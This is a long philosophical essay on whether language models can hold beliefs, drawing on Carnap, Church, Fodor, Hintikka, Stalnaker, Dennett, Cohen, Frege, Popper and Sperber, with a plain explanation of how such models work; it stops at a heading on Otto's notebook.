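# Can machines that produce language hold beliefs?

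## Belief, proposition, sentence and assertion

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A belief need not be weighty or even conscious. People believe that they have heads, or that there is a mug on the desk, even while they are thinking about lunch. Philosophers and psychologists care about beliefs mainly because beliefs help explain what people do. For example, someone walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one in it.

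Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reopened the old question of whether a machine could have such an attitude. According to *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the classic literature held that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on rather permissive theories, or only in a borrowed sense. Language models are harder to dismiss because, if their internal representations are complex enough, they might count as believers on a wider range of theories than people used to expect.

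People ordinarily use sentences to tell each other what they believe, so it is easy to assume that a language model believes the sentences it produces.

### One line in four places

Priya believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is written on a forgotten slip of paper from a pub quiz. An actor playing a geography teacher recites it on stage, and a language model prints it when a user asks for the capital of Australia.

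The slip, the actor and the model all produce or carry the same sentence, a string of words in a particular language. "Canberra ist die Hauptstadt Australiens" is a different sentence, yet a German who says it agrees with Priya, because the two sentences express the same proposition. On the usual account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), propositions are whatever sentences express, so two sentences with the same meaning express the same one. Philosophers also want propositions to be the things that are true or false, and the things that people believe, doubt or hope. The entry on propositions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Lewis's suspicion that the notion is a jumble of conflicting demands, and then stipulates a definition, which is probably sensible.

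Unlike the slip of paper, Priya is in a state that would lead her to book a flight to Canberra if she wanted to watch the federal parliament. She would be surprised to find the parliament in Melbourne. She was in the same state yesterday while she was asleep.

The actor's case brings in a fourth item, the act of assertion. To assert is to claim that something is the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, and the German logician Gottlob Frege saw that this act is separate from the content of the words. For example, a speaker who says "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, the embassies will be there" utters the whole sentence on the slip as part of a longer one, without claiming anything about which city is the capital. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, made the general point that a proposition can occur in speech with or without being asserted and still be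 recognizably the same proposition.

The actor utters the whole sentence on its own, with every sign of conviction, but still tells the audience nothing about Australia. Adding "I solemnly assert that" to the script would not change this, because the actor would recite those words too. The slip's writer may have been claiming something or copying out a quiz answer, but nobody is claiming anything by it now. The entry on assertion mentions a similar case, an obsolete label on a bottle, which in a weak sense still presents something as true although no one vouches for it any more.

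eCampusOntario's *Assertion*, a linguistics textbook chapter, says that to assert something is to make public that one believes it. This is why "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it's snowing" sounds absurd. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. The sentence isn't obviously a contradiction, since it could be snowing while the speaker fails to believe it. But liars assert things too. An insincere assertion is defective but still an assertion, so even a genuine assertion is only evidence of a belief, though good evidence when the speaker is sincere. We can't tell from the language model's line alone whether it belongs with Priya's answer to a tourist, the actor's recital or the slip behind the radiator, because the line is identical in every case.

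### Two senses of "belief"

The ambiguity of the word "belief" makes these distinctions harder to keep straight. Brown (1992), in *Direct and Indirect Belief*, points out that it sometimes refers to what someone believes and sometimes to the state of believing it. His example is the belief that it is sunny outside. When he calls this belief true, he means the proposition he believes. When he calls it unshakeable, or says that it played a part in his leaving his coat at home, he means his believing it, since a proposition cannot be unshakeable or cause anyone to act.

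Only what is believed, not the believing of it, can plainly be shared or put in a book. A book called *Beliefs of the Ancient Egyptians* contains propositions, not anyone's believing of them. Millions of people can share the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, just as millions can hear the same news. "Jack believes what Jill said", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, makes sense because the thing believed and the thing said can be the same. But Priya's believing that Canberra is the capital began when she was at school and will end when she forgets it or dies, without affecting her neighbour's. The two of them can be in the same kind of state, but each has her own instance of it, just as two people with the flu have separate cases.

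Brown discusses a more surprising case, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which the two senses differ. A man, whom Brown names Art, has a rheumatoid ailment and says "I have arthritis in my thigh". He is mistaken, since nobody can get arthritis in the thigh. A second Art, with the same personal history and exactly the same inner condition, lives in a community that uses "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. He says the same words but believes something else, which may be correct. The philosopher Kent Bach objected that the first Art lacks the right concept and so never believed he had *arthritis* in his thigh. Brown replies that consistency would then require rejecting much of what people ordinarily say about each other's beliefs. If Brown and Burge are right, a complete description of what goes on inside a person would not settle exactly what that person believes, and it is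 hard to see why a complete description of what goes on inside a machine would settle what the machine believes.

### Attitudes, aboutness, understanding and holism

Belief is the standard example of a *propositional attitude*, a mental state that relates someone to a proposition. Reports of such states have the form "S A that P", as in "Priya (S) believes (A) that Canberra is the capital (P)". Other people might have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as hope or doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the common view that belief-like attitudes differ from desire-like ones in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if Canberra is not the capital, Priya is mistaken, but someone who only wished it were the capital is not.

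Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, argues that believing is neither an attitude to a proposition nor a mental state nor a disposition. He observes that one person may fear what another believes, yet nobody fears a proposition, and that small children and the higher animals can believe that things are so without having any use for propositions. These points have some force against calling belief an attitude to a proposition. They matter less to the question about machines, because Hacker also needs to distinguish understanding a claim from believing it. On his account, whoever believes a claim accepts it, other things being equal, as a reason for thinking, feeling or acting in some way when the occasion arises.

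*Intentionality* is the philosophers' term for being about something, and it has no special connection to intending. Priya's belief is about Canberra. The slip of paper is also about Canberra in a way, but only because English speakers use those words for that city. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys several philosophers who think a model's printed words could be about things in the same way as the slip, by inheriting their reference from the human writing that the model learned from. That would give the machine's output a subject matter, but it would not give the machine a belief, just as the slip has no belief about Canberra.

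*Understanding* a sentence means grasping what it says. A small child may learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she has much idea of what a doctor is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks it is best to say that at some point as she learns, she "half" believes it. So understanding seems to come in degrees, and belief may too. A person can also understand a sentence perfectly without believing it.

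*Holism about belief* is the view that nothing counts as a belief unless it is tied to many other beliefs. Suppose someone says "Canberra is the capital of Australia" but has no idea that Australia is a country, that capitals are cities or that governments sit in them. A holist such as Donald Davidson would deny that this person believes what Priya believes, or perhaps that the person has any definite belief. The usual reply is that people seem able to hold beliefs with very few connections. Someone who knows no chemistry can apparently believe that boron is a chemical element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. There is also a dispute about how well connected human beliefs are. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast the picture of a single web, in which any change can affect the whole, with fragmented models, on which a person can update one belief and leave logically related ones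 unchanged. A standard that required machines to have perfectly connected beliefs might therefore exclude people.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its *weight*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on their connections, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer.

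Text reaches the network in pieces. Software first cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the next token and the terms after the bar are the tokens that precede it. After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained network will give "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce whole essays. The pick often involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

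During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over text and code that often runs to trillions of words. After training, the weights stay fixed unless a developer trains the model further. The *activations*, which are the numbers the network computes from a particular text to make its prediction, change with every text. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into the activations for each token. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention lets the activations for "it" include information about "class".

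The *context window* is the text that the network can take in at one time, including the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. Text outside it has no direct effect on the next token. Information about Canberra can reach an answer either from the weights, as a result of training, or from the context, because somebody has just typed it in. If a user says that in tonight's story Australia has moved its capital to Hobart, the network will probably produce sentences that place the parliament in Hobart, even though its weights have not changed.

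Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text plausibly and is not much use for anything else. If the text so far looks like a quiz sheet full of wrong answers, the plausible continuation may well be another wrong answer. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on example prompts with suitable responses, then adjust it using human rankings of its outputs so that it favours responses people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write out working before they answer. Developers connect some models to databases and other software, so that part of the text they produce works as a command and has effects outside the conversation.

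Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so believes nothing. The inference is mistaken because later training aims at more than prediction, and because the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. A network might get better at predicting sentences about capitals by coming to represent which city is the capital of which country, or by using cruder regularities in the wording. Millière and Buckner also warn that good performance is weak evidence of the competence it seems to display, because it can come from familiar test material or superficial patterns.

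The training objective, then, does not rule out belief, but printing a sentence is not enough to establish it. Philosophers disagree about which other facts about a machine would make it true that it believes something. Some require a sentence in an inner language of thought. Others require only the right dispositions, or behaviour that makes most sense if we ascribe the belief to the machine.

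## Theories on which a belief is a relation to a sentence

Propositions are hard to build a theory on because they can't be observed and philosophers disagree about when two sentences express the same one. Sentences are less mysterious, since anyone can write one down. So it was natural to try to explain belief as a relation between a believer and a sentence rather than a proposition.

### Carnap's analysis and Church's objection

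The logician Rudolf Carnap made the best-known early attempt, in his book *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). His idea was that a report of what someone believes is really about what that person is disposed to say yes to. He couldn't just say that "Priya believes that the shop is shut" means that Priya is disposed to say yes to "The shop is shut", because plenty of people who believe that the shop is shut know no English. So his analysis was roughly this:

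> Priya is disposed to respond affirmatively to some sentence that means in its own language what "The shop is shut" means in English.

Insincere answers are a problem for Carnap's analysis. A man who secretly thinks that the earth is flat, but is too embarrassed to admit it, will say yes to "The earth is round". A habitual liar who knows that it is round will say no. Carnap could have required the person to be honest, but being honest here means saying yes to what you believe, so the analysis would rely on the notion it was supposed to explain. The embarrassed flat-earther is the more relevant case for machines, because a program that prints "yes" after true sentences has the disposition the analysis requires, whatever else is happening inside it.

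In 1950 Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published a separate objection, based on translation. Suppose that Jürgen reads German but no English. If we translate the ordinary report for him as "Priya glaubt, dass der Laden zu ist", he learns what Priya thinks about a shop. If we translate Carnap's analysis instead, the words inside the quotation marks have to stay in English, because the analysis is about those very words. Jürgen then learns only that Priya is disposed to say yes to something that means whatever "The shop is shut" means in English, and he doesn't know what that is.

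A correct translation keeps the meaning of the original. If the report and the analysis had the same meaning in English, their translations would have the same meaning in German, and Jürgen would learn the same thing from both. He doesn't, so the report and the analysis differ in meaning. English speakers easily miss the difference because they can't help understanding the quoted words.

Church also made the point without using German. To infer the ordinary report from Carnap's sentence, you need the extra information that "The shop is shut" means in English that the shop is shut. This is a fact about English, which might have developed differently, and a claim about Priya and a shop shouldn't depend on it.

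Carnap replied that he had claimed only that his analysis was logically equivalent to the report, not synonymous with it. By that standard, it doesn't matter that Jürgen learns different things from the two. But the point about the missing fact still applies, because the report doesn't follow from the analysis without that fact. Carnap answered that by a language he meant a system defined by its rules, not something people happened to speak in 1950, so a given sentence couldn't have meant anything else in it. That restores the equivalence, but it is an odd defense of an analysis whose examples were all in ordinary English and German.

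Other defenders objected to the translation. A translator who puts a novel into German also translates the quoted dialogue, so they saw no reason for "The shop is shut" to stay in English. But quoted words sometimes should stay in English. Translating them in "'Shut' rhymes with 'hut'" produces nonsense. Carnap's analysis is about English words in the same way, because it names a particular string, and a sentence that names a different string is about something else.

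Carnap changed his theory. According to Ambrus's *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei*, by 1954 he was proposing to treat belief as a theoretical construct, and in 1955 he said that he had already thought of it that way when he wrote *Meaning and Necessity*. On the revised view, Priya stands in some relation to "The shop is shut" as a sentence of English, and her behaviour is evidence of the relation but doesn't define it. She needn't know English, or any language. This solves the problem of the liars, but Jürgen still can't tell what Priya believes.

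### Fortnights and fourteen days

Church himself concluded, in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), that we should say people believe propositions if we want to preserve certain features of how people ordinarily report speech and thought. But then he needed to say when two sentences express the same proposition, which turned out to be hard.

Carnap had suggested that two sentences give the same belief when they have the same structure and their matching parts are logically equivalent. Church showed that this is too loose. Let P be the property of being less than 3. Let Q be the property that a positive whole number *n* has if there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* such that

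$$x^n + y^n = z^n$$

Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had proved in 1954, implies that the numbers with P are exactly the numbers with Q. So if the theorem is true, Carnap's criterion lets us swap P and Q. Yet someone who hopes to refute the theorem may believe that some number has Q and lacks P, without believing that some number has P and lacks P. Church therefore required the matching parts to be synonymous, a stricter condition than logical equivalence.

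Benson Mates's puzzle seems to show that even synonyms aren't close enough. "Fortnight" means a period of fourteen days. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that a certain Roman consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a fortnight. But a philosopher might well doubt that whoever believes that it lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. If so, replacing a word with its synonym can turn a true report of someone's doubts into a false one, and the words seem to matter after all.

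Church again translated the claims into German. German has no single word for "fortnight", so both claims become the same German sentence, and the report that Mates doubts one but not the other becomes a contradiction. Church concluded that Mates had no such doubt, whatever he said about himself. He thought Mates must have been doubting something about English, namely whether everyone who fits the description "believes that the consulate lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the description with "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight".

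Church has to say that the doubter is wrong about what he doubts, which is a bold claim. Tyler Burge objected that a doubt about the words leads back to a doubt about the things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* presents his objection using truisms, such as that someone fits the description "is an attorney" just in case that person is an attorney. Anyone who accepts these truisms can convert one doubt into the other. The encyclopedia answers that a person must know what "attorney" means in English before taking that step. That may be right, but it seems to conflict with Church's stipulation that the doubter knows English well enough that the doubt is not about what "fortnight" means. The encyclopedia also acknowledges that Church never explained how someone who understands both phrases could have even the doubt about words.

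Church's argument looks strong to me as an argument about what belief reports mean. But the puzzle about fortnights suggests that something in the believer is more finely divided than propositions, and it might be sentence-like.

### Sentences in the head

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that a belief is a relation to a sentence in the mind. According to his *language of thought* hypothesis, thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner code that all humans share but nobody speaks or reads. Priya and Jürgen speak no common language, but when both believe that the shop is shut, each has an inner sentence with that content.

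Church's objection doesn't apply to this version. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, explains that the defenders of mental sentences are mostly offering a hypothesis about what beliefs turn out to be, not analysing the meaning of "believes", and that they will use evidence from anywhere. Similarly, a child can understand "water" without ever having heard of hydrogen, and this doesn't refute a chemist's claim that water is H₂O.

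The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the hypothesis with a robot whose memory contains a sentence of machine language that we would translate as "The chemical formula for water is H2O". When someone asks the robot what elements water contains, it retrieves the sentence, combines it with others according to its rules and produces a suitable answer. Fodor holds that humans work in broadly the same way, with a different code, and that to believe something is to have an inner sentence with that content playing a belief-like role. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in the person's "belief box", a metaphor for this role. The same sentence could instead play the role of a hope or a fear.

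Storage alone gets you nowhere near this. Stich imagines that surgeons open his head and find a tiny screen covered in English sentences. If the sentences turn out to be the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they obviously aren't his beliefs. Suppose instead that the screen keeps a perfect list of what he believes, so that "There is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant walks up and vanishes when it leaves. That still isn't enough. If the surgeons could take the screen out without changing anything he thinks or does, it would be a mere by-product of his beliefs, like a meter on a machine. (Daniel Dennett has a story about a surgeon who writes a sentence in a patient's brain, with a similar moral.)

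Now suppose that a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". We can test whether the first two sentences cause the device to add the third by covering up "Sven is an Italian" and seeing whether "Sven loves pasta" still appears. If the sentences also help to produce decisions in this way, Stich thinks we could safely say that having a belief is a relation to an inner sentence.

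Stich compares the brain to the cassettes of recorded books that he played on his way to work, which are covered in sentences that you can't see by looking. For a brain state to count as an encoded sentence, words would have to map to types of neural state, and at least some of the relations between words, such as coming next in the sentence, would have to map to relations between those states. He doubts that any fully general rule determines when such a mapping counts.

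A language model's context window is like Stich's screen in that it contains English sentences from which the network computes further sentences, and deleting the line about Sven might well change the output. But the window also holds questions, jokes, instructions and any falsehoods the user has typed, so a sentence can be in the window without being in a belief box. If a model has anything like a belief box, it would have to consist in the network treating some contents differently from others. It wouldn't have to involve English, because Fodor's code is not a spoken language. Some philosophers, such as Gilbert Harman and Peter Carruthers, do tie the structure of inner representations more closely to the language a person has learned.

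### Why think the inner states are sentences?

Fodor's main arguments start from two features of thought. Thought is *productive*, meaning that people can believe indefinitely many things, including things nobody has considered before, such as that the prime minister of Australia has never ironed a flag. It is also *systematic*, in that anyone who can believe that Sydney is bigger than Canberra can also believe that Canberra is bigger than Sydney, even if they find only one of these plausible.

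Sentences have both features because their parts can be combined in new ways. A creature whose inner states had no parts might go into state alpha when it is raining and state beta when it is raining and windy, but alpha would not be a component of beta. Each new belief would need a new state, and it would be a coincidence if a creature that could believe, say, that Ann saw Bob could also believe that Bob saw Ann. Fodor infers that human representations have parts, which combine as they do in a language.

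Warmbrōd (1989), in *Beliefs and sentences in the head*, also argues that we can identify what someone believes only by matching the causal relations among their states to inferences in a natural language. If Priya's belief that all Italians love pasta and her belief that Sven is Italian together cause her to believe that Sven loves pasta, the causal pattern matches the form of a valid argument. Warmbrōd holds that only things with syntactic structure can stand in such relations, so beliefs must be sentences in the brain.

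I think these arguments are good reasons to believe that the states have structure, but weaker reasons to believe that the structure is linguistic, because maps also have parts that recombine. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They claimed that a network either implements a system of structured symbols or leaves systematicity unexplained. So a defender of Fodor can't assume that language models lack inner sentences merely because they are networks, since the weights might implement such a system. Some philosophers think instead that networks have representations whose structure isn't language-like.

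### The deduction model

Researchers in artificial intelligence had a practical use for inner sentences, because a robot that plans around other agents needs to predict what they will conclude from what they already believe. In a 1979 paper on belief sentences, Robert Moore and Gary Hendrix started from computational models in which a believer has a store of expressions in an internal language. A belief report is then true because of what is in the store. Moore and Hendrix also argued that a competent speaker can know what a sentence means without knowing the conditions under which it is true. That would explain how people can understand the word "believes" without having heard of any such store.

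Kurt Konolige's deduction model, from the mid-1980s, makes the idea precise. An agent has a base set of sentences, written Δ, and a set of rules for deriving new sentences, written *R*. The agent believes every sentence φ that it can derive from the base by its own rules:

$$\text{Bel}(\Delta, R) = \{\varphi : \Delta \vdash_R \varphi\}$$

Suppose that Priya's base set has three sentences in it, with English standing in for the inner code:

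1. Canberra is the capital.
2. If Canberra is the capital, the parliament is in Canberra.
3. If the parliament is in Canberra, the prime minister works in Canberra.

Priya's only rule lets her derive "Y" from "X" and "If X, Y". She derives from sentences 1 and 2 that the parliament is in Canberra, and from that and sentence 3 that the prime minister works in Canberra. She can derive nothing more, so on this model she believes exactly five sentences.

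"If Canberra is the capital, the prime minister works in Canberra" is not one of the five. It follows logically from sentences 2 and 3, but Priya has no rule for joining two conditionals. If we give her that rule, she believes the sentence. We can therefore use the model to describe reasoners who are better or worse at logic by changing their rules and keeping their base sets the same.

The model still attributes too many beliefs, because it counts a sentence as believed however many steps the derivation takes. It can also attribute too few. On this model, an agent with "It is raining and it is windy" in its base, but no rule for taking "and" apart, does not believe that it is raining. We could avoid this by choosing sensible rules, but then we would be using our ordinary judgments about belief to choose the rules, so the model would not explain those judgments.

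### Hintikka's possible worlds and logical omniscience

The deduction model was partly a response to a tidier theory with no sentences in it. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defined belief by the possibilities that a believer leaves open. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. Some worlds fit everything Priya believes and others don't. She believes that Canberra is the capital if it is the capital in every world that fits. In symbols, with *B* for "believes", *a* for the believer and *wR*ₐ*v* for "world *v* fits everything that *a* believes in world *w*":

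$$B_a p \text{ is true at } w \iff p \text{ is true at every } v \text{ such that } w R_a v$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap also invented what became possible-worlds semantics, which Hintikka, Saul Kripke and others developed.

The trouble comes from the word "every". Suppose that Priya believes *p*, and that *q* follows logically from *p*. Then *p* is true in every world that fits her beliefs. Because *q* follows from *p*, there is no possible world where *p* is true and *q* is false. So *q* is also true in every world that fits her beliefs, and by the definition she believes *q*. This holds for any *q*, however long the proof, so she believes all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*.

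On Hintikka's account, Priya automatically believes the missing conditional in the Canberra example. She also believes every truth of logic, because those are true in all worlds. If two of her beliefs contradict each other, no world fits them, and she trivially believes everything. As Stich remarks, each of us probably has at least one contradictory pair of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Language* points out that if necessarily equivalent sentences express one proposition, all the theorems of pure mathematics express the same one, so anyone who believes one theorem believes them all.

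One response is that the definition describes an ideal reasoner, or what a person is committed to. That is fine for many purposes, but it doesn't answer our question about Priya. Hintikka later allowed "impossible" worlds, where the laws of logic fail. This blocks the argument but loses some of the appeal of possible worlds, because someone now has to say which impossibilities a given believer leaves open.

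### Maps, possibilities and states of affairs

David Lewis, Elisabeth Camp and others have argued that the inner representations are, or can be, more like maps. Map symbols that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river, and you can rearrange them to show indefinitely many landscapes. So maps, like sentences, are systematic and productive.

Maps also update automatically. If you move the mountain five kilometres north on a map, you also change its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis. If you change the distance in a list of sentences, every other sentence stays the same until somebody works out the consequences. People often seem to adjust many beliefs at once without effort, which supports the view that beliefs are like maps. But they also sometimes fail to adjust them and end up with inconsistent beliefs, which sentences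 explain better because it is difficult to draw an inconsistent map. You could suppose that a person has several maps, but then you have to explain how the maps are related. It is also difficult to draw a map that shows some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many.

Robert Stalnaker drops inner representations from the definition of belief. In his *Inquiry* (1984), to believe something is roughly to be in a state that disposes you to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the belief were true. What you believe is a set of possible worlds, and you needn't have a sentence for it. This brings back the problem of logical omniscience. Stalnaker answers first that a person can be in several separate belief states and may never have put two of them together, and second that someone who is unsure about a theorem is really unsure what the sentence stating it means. The second answer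 is close to what Church said about Mates and about as hard to accept, because a mathematician who understands every word of a conjecture still seems to wonder about the numbers.

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that philosophers' accounts of belief centred too much on language. On the view she developed in the 1980s, people believe *states of affairs*, actual or merely possible, such as there being water over the next dune. To believe that there is water there is to be disposed, given your needs and circumstances, to act as if there were. Assenting to a sentence is only one of many relevant behaviours. A thirsty dog can have this disposition as well as its owner can, contrary to Davidson's view that thought requires language.

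Marcus concluded that nobody can believe something impossible, because there is no such state of affairs to be related to. On her view, someone who sincerely says that Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets, when both names refer to Venus, doesn't believe it but only thinks she does. Few philosophers have followed her on this. Her general point that philosophers overrate verbal behaviour is still useful here, because a program that only prints sentences shows us no other kind.

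In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) thinks that a person's beliefs are partly made up of dispositions to use the meaningful sentences of a shared language. His account also relies on the contents of the person's perceptions and on dispositions to act in other ways. He rejects the common view that public languages get all their meaning from the thoughts of individual speakers.

### Belief, opinion and acceptance

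Perhaps Marcus and her opponents were talking about different things. Suppose Tom has read about yoghurt and sincerely argues that it is fine the day after the date on the pot. Then he finds a pot dated yesterday and throws it away. It is unclear whether he believes that the yoghurt is fine, because his behaviour conflicts with the sentence he defends.

Ronald de Sousa suggested in 1971 that there are two attitudes in such cases. One is an underlying degree of confidence, which guides what a person does. The other is assent, which is all or nothing, and which he described as a kind of bet on the truth of a sentence. Dennett took this up in his 1978 essay "How to Change Your Mind", calling the underlying states "beliefs" and the results of the bets "opinions". On his view, animals have beliefs, but only creatures with language have opinions. Tom has the opinion that the yoghurt is fine but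 doesn't believe it. Much of what people call making up their minds is forming an opinion, and their behaviour may or may not follow.

L. Jonathan Cohen made a different distinction, between belief and acceptance, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when you consider the matter, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to think or do. You can choose what to accept, but you can't choose what to believe in this sense. A barrister may accept for the purposes of the trial that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty. Cohen also thought that people are committed to the consequences of what they accept but needn't believe the consequences of what they believe. This moves the problem of logical omniscience from belief to acceptance, where it is easier to tolerate.

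According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett acknowledges that, on his view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would have beliefs if its moves are hard to predict from its programming but fairly easy to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Such a machine would have no opinions, because it has no sentences to bet on.

Opinion seems to fit a language model better than belief does, since a model has plenty of sentences, but an opinion is a sentence that someone has settled on. To have settled on an answer, a model should at least give the same one when we ask again, or ask in German. A model that prints "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next hasn't settled on either. De Sousa and Dennett also attribute opinions to creatures that already have beliefs, and a person's bets reflect those beliefs to some extent. It isn't clear that anything could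 have opinions without beliefs, or that we should still call them opinions if it did.

Cohen's definitions give a different result. A model that puts the parliament in Hobart for the length of a user's story is using a premise within a limited context, which looks a lot like acceptance. But Cohen thinks people decide what to accept, and it isn't obvious that the model decides anything. Belief in his sense requires a disposition to feel that something is true. So a machine that feels nothing has no beliefs, however well it reasons, and we can't tell from a transcript of its answers whether it feels anything.

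Konolige's model sets no such condition. A program with a base set and some rules "believes" whatever it can derive, but this is a modeller's definition and doesn't settle whether the program believes anything in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear how to apply the definition to a language model, which doesn't come with a list of base sentences we could read off. Someone who follows Fodor would have to look for structured states inside the network, then interfere with one of them and see what else changes, as Stich did with the line about Sven.

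## What is copied when a belief is communicated

Priya finds the shop closed and texts Tom, "Shop's shut." Tom believes her and stays at home. People would say she has shared her belief with him, but she still has all of it. If she has an inner sentence, as Fodor supposed, it is still in her head. Only a string of characters went from her phone to his.

### Frege and the hammer

In his 1918 essay "The Thought", Frege contrasts communicating a thought with handing over a hammer. By a "thought" he means roughly what other philosophers call a proposition, so it is not an event in anyone's mind. When Priya tells Tom that the shop is shut, the thought does not leave her the way a hammer would pass from her hand to his, and she never had control of it.

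Frege used the word "idea" only for things that belong to a single mind, such as sense impressions, feelings and mental images. If Priya and a colour-blind friend look at a strawberry plant, each has a private impression of the berries. Frege argued that thoughts can't be private, because then each person would have their own Pythagorean theorem, and two mathematicians who seemed to disagree about it would be discussing different things. Since thoughts aren't physical objects either, he concluded, "A third realm must be recognized" (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Why Thoughts Are Not In The Head*, 2019).

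On this account, Priya and Tom can share the same thought, but each has to grasp it and judge it true for themselves.

Frege found it hard to explain how a private mind grasps something that is neither mental nor physical. Near the end of the essay he mentions a "non-sensible something" that lets people out of their inner worlds, but he doesn't make clear what it is. *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse, 2015) rejects another commentator's suggestion that we grasp thoughts by means of ideas, and argues that we grasp them through language. Even if that is right, training a machine entirely on language doesn't show that it grasps thoughts, because the slip of paper from the pub quiz also has language on it and grasps nothing.

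### Popper's unread books

Karl Popper adopted something like Frege's third realm, but his consists of things that people make. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) distinguishes the world of physical objects, the world of mental states and dispositions to act, and a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments, including the contents of books. Beliefs belong to the world of mental states, while scientific knowledge, which Popper called knowledge without a knower, belongs to the third world and doesn't depend on anyone believing it.

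He argued for this by imagining a disaster that destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything anyone has learned about how to use them. If the libraries survive and people can still learn from them, civilization may recover after much suffering, but if the libraries are destroyed too, it won't recover for many thousands of years. People have lost the same learning in both cases, so the difference must come from what is in the books.

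Popper argues that a book contains objective knowledge even if nobody reads it, as long as someone could in principle decipher it. He compares an unread book to a wasps' nest, which is still a nest after the wasps have left. He also imagines a computer that calculates and prints a long series of books of logarithms. Nobody wrote these books, and nobody may ever look at most of the figures, but in his view each figure contains objective knowledge. In a later lecture, *Three Worlds*, he adds that editions of the Bible may look very different and still be copies of the same book if they contain the same sequence of sentences.

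The argument from the disaster has a gap. Popper lets the survivors keep their capacity to learn from books, which is a fact about their minds. If they lost that capacity but kept the libraries, they would be no better off than if the libraries had burned. So the contents of books can't do anything on their own, though this doesn't refute the claim that books have contents. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes the related objection that Popper never reconciled the independence of theories with the creative role he gave to their critics.

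It is also odd to call all of this "knowledge", since Popper includes false theories. He says he doesn't care whether he is entitled to the word. It may not matter for our purposes either, because he never suggests that a library *believes* what is in it. He thought that belief mattered little to science, because scientists can write a theory down, criticise it and discard it if it is false, whereas an animal dies with its false beliefs. A language model's answers fit his scheme as easily as the logarithms do, since somebody can learn a theory from an answer whether or not the machine believes it.

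### Sperber on rebuilding

Tom has to do more than unpack what Priya sent, contrary to what Frege and Popper suggest. Her message doesn't specify which shop or which day. Tom works out that she means the corner shop, today, because he had asked her to pick up some milk. Someone who knew the shopkeeper was ill might read the same two words and start to worry about the shopkeeper.

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber built a theory of culture on cases like this. With the linguist Deirdre Wilson, he argued that an utterance gives the hearer evidence of what the speaker means, and the hearer has to infer the rest. *Culture as a virus* reproduces a summary by the writer Clay Shirky, according to which all culture is transmitted through two kinds of step: people make their mental representations public, and they form mental versions of the public ones they encounter. Neither step copies a state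 of one mind directly into another.

Sperber used this against the theory of *memes*, units of culture that supposedly spread from mind to mind by copying, much as genes spread from body to body. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that each item in a chain can closely resemble the one before without inheriting its features from it. Suppose that people in a line each look at the previous person's drawing and reproduce it from memory. A meaningless scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star is still a star at the end of the line. This is mainly because each person already knows what a star looks like, so they recognize the drawing as a star and draw another one, ignoring the previous person's wobbles. *The trouble with memes* goes further and treats accurate transmission of cultural information as the exception.

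Some information, such as a phone number, does get through intact. Tom's belief about the shop probably matches Priya's in most ways that matter, but only because he already knew so much about shops, milk and Priya. If readers always supply this much background knowledge, a language model's answer may seem to show more understanding than the model contributed.

### Otto's notebook

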